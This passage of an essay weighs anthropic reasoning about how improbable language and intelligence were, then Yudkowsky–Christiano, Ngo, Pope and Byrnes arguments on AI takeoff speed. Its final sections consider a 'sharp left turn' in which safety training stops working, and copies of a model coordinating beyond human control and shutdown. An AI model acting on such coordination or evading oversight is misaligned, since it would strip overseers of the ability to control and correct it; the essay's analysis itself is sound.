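### Evidence that selection leaves alone

Zhu's critics asked whether humans would allow a second species. Shulman and Bostrom treat a similar possibility more carefully. If the first species with humanlike intelligence usually prevents others from evolving, most civilisations will be alone even where such intelligence evolves easily. The absence of a second species would then be weak evidence of how hard it was for the first to cross the threshold.

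This is the most defensible version of Zhu's argument, but it doesn't explain why the first crossing took so long. It also applies only to the time since humans became able to interfere. Shulman and Bostrom mention that an intelligent species might not block others if it couldn't handle objects well enough to develop technology, with whales and dolphins as a possible example. A speaking dolphin might have had no effect on the evolution of apes.

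They also point out that selection affects only what observers need. Our ancestors must have acquired every trait necessary for observers, however improbable, but a trait that evolved separately in other lineages did not have to evolve there. Suppose echolocation evolves either on one per cent of planets like ours or on all of them, and we initially think these two possibilities equally likely. Since observers don't need echolocation, its presence on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first.

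Shulman and Bostrom apply this to intelligence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved good memories and tool use, as did crows and elephants. Evolving this level of intelligence from a simple nervous system was therefore probably not extraordinarily difficult, although the early nervous system itself may have been a lucky accident.

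The same reasoning applies to the components of language. Human observers could exist even if birds, whales and seals couldn't learn new sounds by ear, so the fact that these animals can is evidence that this ability can evolve without extraordinary luck. The ability to learn symbols is also widespread. But as far as anyone knows, no other living lineage has open-ended grammar, so its evolution could have been almost arbitrarily improbable.

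A trait can evolve repeatedly and still depend on a lucky development in a common ancestor. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but they all use opsins, proteins already present in the animals' common ancestor. Some similarly obscure feature might have prepared both birds and primates to learn sounds. Shulman and Bostrom also warn that an animal can match human ancestors in behaviour but have a brain that evolution cannot easily extend. For example, a songbird's method of learning sequences might never lead to sentences, however much it improved.

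### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter used the timing of human evolution to argue that intelligent observers are rare. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of some 10 billion years. Carter compared this lifetime with the average time that intelligence would take to evolve if a planet stayed habitable indefinitely, which nobody knows:

- If that average were much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, intelligence should have appeared when Earth was young.
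- If the two were about equal, this would be an odd coincidence, because the evolution of brains and the burning of stars seem unrelated.
- If the average were much longer, most planets would never have observers, and those that did would tend to get them late.

Carter chose the last possibility. As Mills and colleagues explain, he attributed the long average time to one or two hard steps, and proposed as candidates the origin of the genetic code and a final breakthrough in brain development. Prokopenko and colleagues proposed much the same two steps in their conjecture about a language threshold, but explained their difficulty differently.

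If a hard step takes 100 billion years on average and a planet is habitable for 5 billion, the chance of completing the step is about 5 per cent. Doubling the time doubles that chance. It quadruples the chance of completing two hard steps in sequence, and multiplies the chance of completing five by 32. In general, the chance of completing *n* hard steps in time *t* is proportional to *t*^*n*. The more hard steps there are, the later in the habitable period successful planets tend to complete the last one.

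The steps also tend to be evenly spaced on planets where all of them happen. Shulman and Bostrom quote an illustration by the economist Robin Hanson. Someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The average times for the locks are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, so failure is almost certain. But in the rare successful attempts, the three hardest locks take about equally long, typically 0.2 or 0.3 hours each. Even if one lock normally took a million years, its time in a successful attempt would be much the same. An attempt succeeds only if every hard lock opens unusually quickly, so the times don't show how hard each one was.

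On average, *n* hard steps divide the available time into *n* + 1 equal parts, the last being the time left after the final step. With five steps, the final one would come about 83 per cent of the way through. Carter originally took the Sun's whole lifetime as the available time, which fitted only one or two steps. By later estimates, life on Earth has only about another 1 to 1.9 billion years left. If 1 billion years remain, humans arrived about 82 per cent of the way through, which fits four or five steps. Carter returned to the argument in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

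The timing sets a loose limit on how many hard steps there were. Hanson calculated that if there were seven and Earth had 1.1 billion years left, 21 per cent of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. Hundreds of hard steps would be very difficult to reconcile with so much time remaining.

Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has probably occurred since the human line split from that of chimpanzees. As a rough calculation, suppose there were five hard steps and the last was very recent. The other four would be scattered over 4.5 billion years, so the chance that any of them fell in the past 6 million years is about 0.5 per cent. Language could be one hard step, but it is unlikely to have needed several recent changes that were each extraordinarily improbable. If it required many capacities, most of them either evolved long before hominins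 or were reasonably easy to add. The calculation doesn't show that language was a hard step.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) notes that researchers introduced the mathematical model Carter used in 1953, to describe how cancer develops through a series of rare mutations. They have since confirmed the pattern it predicts and sometimes use it to estimate the number of mutations. But they can test the model on data from many patients, while Carter had data from only one planet.

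The model also assumes that a failed step can be attempted again. *If Loud Aliens* describes an alternative, the try-once step, where a system has one chance to reach the right state and is otherwise stuck for good. Suppose the first nervous system to evolve on a planet always takes over and cannot later be replaced, but only one design in a million can support language. Observers would then need enormous luck to exist, but that luck would add no time to their evolution, so it could not be detected from the timing. Therefore, even if the model counts the hard steps correctly, it cannot limit how improbable language was overall.

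### Did humans have to wait for the right conditions?

Carter dismissed the possibility that intelligence evolves easily but had to wait. Mills and colleagues defend it. They argue that humans appeared late because Earth's surface was at first unsuitable for them and for some of the steps leading to them, such as complex cells and animals. In their account, each of these steps became possible only after slow processes had changed the environment, for instance by adding oxygen to the air, and then happened fairly quickly.

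This challenges Carter's assumption that biological evolution and the planet's physical history have unrelated timescales. It also relies less on luck. But Mills and colleagues acknowledge that the spacing of the most popular candidates for hard steps fits Carter's model. These candidates are the origins of life, of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, of complex cells, of animals, and of *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average about 840 million years, and the longest is only two to three times the shortest.

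In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a reply to a preprint of their paper, Hanson grants that any particular step might have had to wait for the environment, but objects that this leaves several facts unexplained. Life appeared about 400 million years after Earth became habitable, about a billion years remain before the planet becomes uninhabitable, and the gaps between major steps are of broadly similar length. The hard-steps model predicts this pattern. If the steps waited for oxygen and other conditions, there is no obvious reason for the gaps to resemble the time remaining, and Hanson sees this resemblance as a remarkable coincidence.

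The coincidence is less remarkable than he suggests. If the time left could have been anything from 0.1 to 5 billion years, with every doubling equally likely, it would have about a 26 per cent chance of falling between 0.5 and 1.4 billion years, roughly the range of the gaps. Some researchers also treat even spacing as a mark of a hard step, which could influence which events they list and therefore how even the spacing looks. The spacing is therefore only modest evidence for hard steps.

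Hanson's other objection is that astronomers see no civilisations elsewhere. He estimates that a civilisation visible from far away appears only about once per million galaxies. If nothing on the way to humans was improbable, something after our stage must almost always stop civilisations from spreading. In a note added in February 2025, after the final version of the paper appeared, he complained that it still did not discuss this. The paper does predict that, if there are no hard steps, signs of technology should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Astronomers have searched too little so far for the lack of such signs to refute this prediction, but finding them would seriously weaken Carter's argument.

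For language, the important difference between the two accounts is when it could first have evolved. A wait for suitable environmental conditions could explain why no trilobite had language. But the changes in oxygen that made large animals possible came hundreds of millions of years before hominins, so oxygen cannot explain why no dinosaur, early whale or monkey had it. To argue that language evolves easily but became possible only recently, Mills and colleagues would need some later condition, perhaps in the history of primates. If they found one, the high rates that Zhu's argument needs would again fit the evidence.

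### Two ways to reason about observers

The calculations so far have treated humans as typical of observers on planets where language evolved. Philosophers call this the self-sampling assumption. Shulman and Bostrom define it as the assumption that observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers in their reference class, the group they count themselves in. Many philosophers add or prefer the self-indication assumption, under which your existence favours hypotheses with many observers over those with few.

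Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know this, and then learn that your room is one of the first ten.

| | Before you learn your room | After you learn your room |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | Heads and tails equally likely | Heads 100 times as likely |
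| Self-indication added | Tails 100 times as likely | Heads and tails equally likely |

Under the self-sampling assumption alone, your existence doesn't favour either result, but a low number is much less surprising if there are only ten rooms. Under the self-indication assumption, tails is initially favoured because it creates 100 times as many people, but the low number cancels this advantage.

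The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions also lead to different conclusions about how likely language is to evolve. Suppose there are a trillion suitable planets, and we initially think it equally likely that language evolves on one in ten of them or on one in ten billion. Then 100 billion planets have speakers in the first case, and 100 in the second. Our having language doesn't favor either case under self-sampling, because every speaker in both cases finds that language evolved on their planet. Self-indication makes the first case a billion times as likely as the second, because it has a billion times as many planets with speakers.

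The same difference appears in the table of crossing rates. The self-sampling assumption gives the density that allows for selection. To apply the self-indication assumption, we multiply that density by the share of planets that ever have speakers, 1 − *e*^(−λ*T*), assuming that each such planet has about the same number of speakers. This cancels the division that allowed for selection, leaving λ*e*^(−λ*t*), the density that ignores it. The freak accident again fits about 5,000 times worse than one crossing per 100 million years. So whether selection weakens the evidence against an accident depends on which assumption is right.

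Both assumptions count against very high rates. If the clock started 66 million years ago, one crossing per 10 million years fits 38 times worse than one per 100 million under either assumption. Shulman and Bostrom make a similar point about intelligence as a whole. If intelligence always appeared early, few planets would have observers who arrived as late as we did, so the self-indication assumption seems to favour a middling difficulty over the easiest possible evolution.

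However, the self-indication assumption has strange consequences. Someone who thought there was even a tiny chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us would have to become certain that it does. They could also become almost certain that intelligence evolves easily, despite overwhelming biological evidence that it doesn't. Philosophers call this the presumptuous philosopher problem, because people seem to settle scientific questions just by noticing their own existence.

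Brewer and colleagues try to avoid this by combining the chance that a particular observer exists with the chance of picking that observer out of everyone who exists. A more crowded universe raises the first chance and lowers the second, and the two effects cancel. Only the chance that there is anyone at all remains. If *p* is the chance that observers arise on one planet, and there are *N* suitable planets, our existence supports a value of *p* in proportion to:

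1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each planet has probability *p* of producing observers, the probability that at least one of a million planets does so is almost 1 if *p* is one in a thousand, 0.63 if it is one in a million, and 0.001 if it is one in a billion. Our existence is therefore evidence against observers being so rare that the universe would probably have none, but it is little evidence about how common they are beyond that. Even if language is very unlikely to evolve on any one planet, it would evolve somewhere in a universe with enough planets.

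One difficulty with self-sampling is that people have to choose a reference class. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice doesn't affect the important conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question. But it can matter for language. Suppose speakers make up a thousandth of the conscious animals on any planet that has speakers, and all planets have equally many conscious animals. If language evolves on one planet in ten, a randomly chosen conscious animal has a one in 10,000 chance of being a speaker. If it evolves on one planet in a thousand, the chance is one in a million. Someone who includes speechless animals in the class should therefore take their own ability to speak as favoring the first possibility by a factor of 100, while someone who includes only speakers should take it as favoring neither. Animals without language can't ask the question, which is a reason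 to leave them out, but philosophers haven't agreed on whether that reason is sufficient.

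## What do AI forecasters infer from the human case?

Zhu's essay on language belonged to a series about forecasting artificial intelligence. The threshold claim matters to such forecasts because, if a small change to an ape's brain enormously increased what apes could achieve, a small improvement to a machine might do the same for machines. Forecasters call this a fast takeoff. In a slow takeoff, by one common definition, the world economy would double in four years before it first doubled in one. Even a four-year doubling would mean growth of about 19 per cent a year, some five times the recent rate.

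### A small difference in brains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, expects a fast takeoff. Paul Christiano, who also works on making AI safe, thinks a slow one more likely. In a long exchange of messages, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about what the human case shows. Yudkowsky's inference runs roughly as follows:

1. Chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's machinery but not even 10 per cent of humans' effect on the world.
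2. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so it cannot have equipped people separately for physics, metallurgy and every other field they have mastered.
3. A modest addition to an ape's brain must therefore have brought ability in many fields at once.
4. If such an addition is possible, AI developers may come across something similar.

With minds, he says, you can "move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side". Brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals were also good enough to build nuclear power stations. Writing and science did not require brains to evolve further, so they could spread very quickly by evolutionary standards.

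Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear reactor, where each generation of neutrons releases the next. If a reactor starts with a million neutrons and each generation is 0.999 times as large as the last, about 45 neutrons remain after 10,000 generations. If each generation is 1.001 times as large, there are about 22 billion. He grants that every powerful system has a slightly weaker predecessor, but thinks the predecessor may come only days or hours earlier and achieve almost nothing.

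His version of the threshold doesn't depend on language. He suggests that chimpanzees might lack the ability to reflect on their own thinking. Evidence that language was not decisive would therefore count against Zhu more than against him.

The comparison between brains and achievements is hard to interpret. Nobody knows how to count the brain's machinery, so the 95 per cent figure is only an illustration. The gap also looks more sudden because the intermediate hominins died out. Most importantly, people 100,000 years ago had nearly the same brains as people today, yet they made up almost none of the weight of land mammals, so much of the difference in achievement arose later, without much change in brains. Yudkowsky could answer that chimpanzees had the same 100,000 years and built nothing comparable. That is good evidence that human brains had something essential, but not that they acquired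 it suddenly.

### What was evolution selecting?

Christiano had already replied to this kind of argument in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length. He argued that natural selection had not been favouring chimpanzees that were good at technology, science or accumulating culture, so it would not be surprising if simple changes could make them much better at these things. Selection does not favour a trait because it will help distant descendants, and an individual gains little from passing knowledge on, even if the group gains a great deal.

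Christiano thinks human ability rose quickly once conditions began to favor it. Similarly, a gardener who selects tomato plants for height for 50 years might see little change in the weight of their fruit. If he then selects for heavy fruit, its weight might double in ten years, even though his method is the same. AI developers select for usefulness from the start, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise more smoothly.

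Yudkowsky agrees that neither chimpanzees nor humans evolved to be generally useful, so the curve for machines should look at least somewhat different. But he objects that a difference between evolution and engineering is no evidence that progress in engineering will be smooth. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* adds that evolution moves in small steps. If small steps produced a jump in ability, some small changes to a mind's design must greatly increase its ability, and developers who search directly for ability may be more likely to find them. A reader replied that there may have been no jump, because selection for general intelligence may have begun late and then made fast but steady progress.

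The two men disagree partly about whether machine ability will improve slowly enough for its effects to keep up. The invented band of toolmakers helps to show why this matters. With feedback between techniques, the band's knowledge grows without limit once its transmission fidelity passes 0.95, whatever natural selection was favouring before. At a fidelity of 0.949, the band would eventually know 1,000 techniques, so if fidelity rises slowly, there are clear signs before the threshold. If it rises quickly, there may be none, because a band that has settled at 20 techniques and then jumps to a fidelity of 0.949 knows only about 39 after 20 generations.

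Christiano has the stronger argument about what the human case shows. A sudden jump in an ability that evolution had not selected for is weak evidence that an ability AI developers constantly measure will jump too. But his reply only removes one reason to expect a fast takeoff. It doesn't rule one out, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

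In 2021 Christiano also predicted that programs that write code would start out almost useless and gradually become much more valuable. Such steady progress would hardly count against Yudkowsky's view, since he said that neither five years of stagnation nor a huge leap within two years would surprise him much. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky could not claim credit for predicting any of these outcomes when his view was compatible with so many.

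### Could developers miss something too?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, asked why chimpanzees lack advanced cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. He gave a very rough probability that each of three explanations is the most important:

| Explanation | Probability | What it would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural skills are of little use to a species without better general and social skills | 40% | Usefulness could jump once other skills are good enough |
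| Natural selection did not directly favour cultural skills | 45% | Developers who select for usefulness could avoid a jump |
| Cultural skills are too complex for a species without better general and social skills | 15% | Some abilities could advance quickly once others are in place |

Only the second explanation supports Christiano. On the first, Ngo points out that raising the chance of copying a skill correctly from 90 to 95 per cent doubles the number of times it is passed on before someone gets it wrong. That number rises steeply as copying improves, but there is no threshold. Skills also differ in difficulty, so a species that slowly became better at copying might acquire them one after another instead of all at once.

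Ngo has doubts about the second explanation too. Conflicts of interest can stop a useful skill from evolving, but chimpanzees help one another in other ways, so it is hard to see why simple culture would have failed to evolve if it was even more useful. He still considers this explanation the most likely, because he can imagine breeders producing chimpanzees with useful cultural skills within a few thousand years.

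Ngo's most important question is whether AI developers are better than evolution at noticing what matters. Researchers largely abandoned neural networks, the basis of today's AI, after the book *Perceptrons* criticised them. Ngo doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted its benefits for chimpanzees. If developers discover something important late, it may also have a larger effect, because they will have far more computing power to apply it with. Developers also train systems on what they can measure, which may not be the ability they want.

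A commenter on Ngo's post gave the best answer, which is that what developers select for matters more than how skilled they are. Developers who kept choosing the most useful systems could make steady progress without understanding why those systems worked. Ngo mentions another reason to expect smooth progress. People can use a machine that does only part of a job because they can do the rest themselves, whereas an ape with part of a language had nobody to make up for what was missing.

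This answer works only for abilities that are useful before they are complete. Developers could overlook an ability for years if it did nothing until it was complete, or if their tests failed to reveal it. We can't learn from the human case whether any such ability remains.

### A channel between generations

Some researchers expect a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields while its safety training stops working. They often cite human evolution as a precedent. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the jump in human abilities had a special cause that AI training lacks.

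Pope says that in most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only genes pass to the next generation. Humans can also pass on what they learn through culture. He supposes that a brain changes what it has learned twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation. If only one part in 10,000 of this reaches the next generation, culture still moves about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. Once humans could pass on learning this way, progress could speed up enormously, even if individual brains were improving at their old pace.

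Pope thinks machine training doesn't waste learning on a comparable scale, so AI has no similar gain to make by preserving it. Developers already use most of their computing power for the learning itself, and their models learn from what earlier generations of people wrote. He accepts that takeoff could be fast for other reasons, such as AI systems speeding up AI research, but expects it to be less abrupt than the human jump.

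Pope's calculation assumes that one change in a brain is worth at least as much as a generation of natural selection, which nobody has measured. His account of other animals is also too simple. Chimpanzees learn from one another and humpback whales copy each other's songs, so animals already passed on learned behavior in some form. Pope can reply that only humans have a store of knowledge that keeps growing. But we don't know what made that store start growing, so we cannot be sure that machines already have whatever caused it.

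The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the best case that they might not. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (January 2025), he argues that human progress comes from people producing and sharing ideas, judging which ones are good, and continuing to build on those they accept. Pope explains only the sharing. Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper, who would come out knowing more mathematics. At the time, he thought publicly available AI models could not do this to any significant degree, because they had no lasting way to discard bad ideas and build on good ones.

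Byrnes made an exception for systems such as AlphaProof, which could keep improving at mathematics because software checked their proofs. Human mathematicians had built up the subject without such software, by judging whether ideas made sense. People rely on the same kind of judgement in fields such as law or military strategy, where no program can check the answer. If machines acquired all three ingredients in those fields too, the human precedent would become relevant again. They might also advance faster than early humans did, because they would start with the knowledge humans have already written down.

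### Does power belong to minds or to societies?

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding objects to the idea that AI will be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees. He attributes the human advantage to two steps from nothing to something: symbolic language and technology that improves over generations. A species can take each step only once. A cleverer machine could improve on our physics, but it could not repeat the change from having no physics to having some.

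Vinding also argues that these changes happened mainly between early humans and people today. Early humans presumably had much the same potential to learn science but nobody to teach them. Human power therefore comes from exchanges among many people and from the tools and records they leave behind. A single machine with a better mind would lack most of these, so Vinding thinks it unlikely to suddenly overtake the rest of the world.

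His account of the past fits the long delay between language and farming. But access to a society's knowledge is not enough, because how much an individual can gain from it also depends on the individual's own mind. The apes Washoe and Kanzi grew up among people, books and tools, and neither came close to using most of what was there.

The argument about the future is weaker, because other large steps may be possible even if nobody can invent language twice. We might not foresee them, just as a chimpanzee could not have foreseen what language would bring. Machines can also use our records and tools, and developers can run thousands of copies that exchange messages. If power belongs to societies rather than individuals, there is reason to watch groups of machines as closely as individual ones.

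### Language models as a test

Humans are the only species with open-ended language, but language models use it too. They have written fluently for several years without becoming dominant, which seems at first to contradict the idea that any new holder of language quickly takes over.

Language models also became much more capable after they were fluent. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected a flaw that had modestly raised its figures for recent models. Both models wrote excellent English, so fluency alone cannot explain the roughly sixtyfold difference. A machine, at least, can be fluent with little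 ability to carry out long tasks.

But their situation differs from that of the first speakers in ways that matter:

| | First speaking hominins | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of their language | They and their ancestors built it | They learned it from human writing |
| Other speakers | None at first | More than 8 billion people |
| Main benefit of language | It saved knowledge that would have died with its owner | It gave access to knowledge that people had already saved |
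| Control over what they did | Their own | Mostly that of companies and users |
| Time available so far | At least 135,000 years, if the capacity is that old | A few years |

In Zhu's account, the first species with language gains an advantage because its rivals lack language. Language models had no such advantage because they appeared in a world that people already controlled. If an established species can keep newcomers from rising, we should expect language models not to be dominant. They have also existed for only a few years, a short time compared with the delay between humans acquiring language and becoming dominant, although machines work much faster than people.

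AI models also face an obstacle that early speakers did not, because people decide which models to run, what tasks to give them and when to switch them off.

People's control over AI models may not last. Copies of a model that exchanged messages might act together in ways nobody had planned, and acting together is one of the benefits that language is supposed to have given early humans. But the copies would still depend on computers that people own and can shut down.

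Language models are good evidence that language is not always enough for dominance, but much weaker evidence about a species that had language when no other did. A closer parallel would be a group of machines that started without human writing, developed their own language and controlled the resources they needed to keep running.
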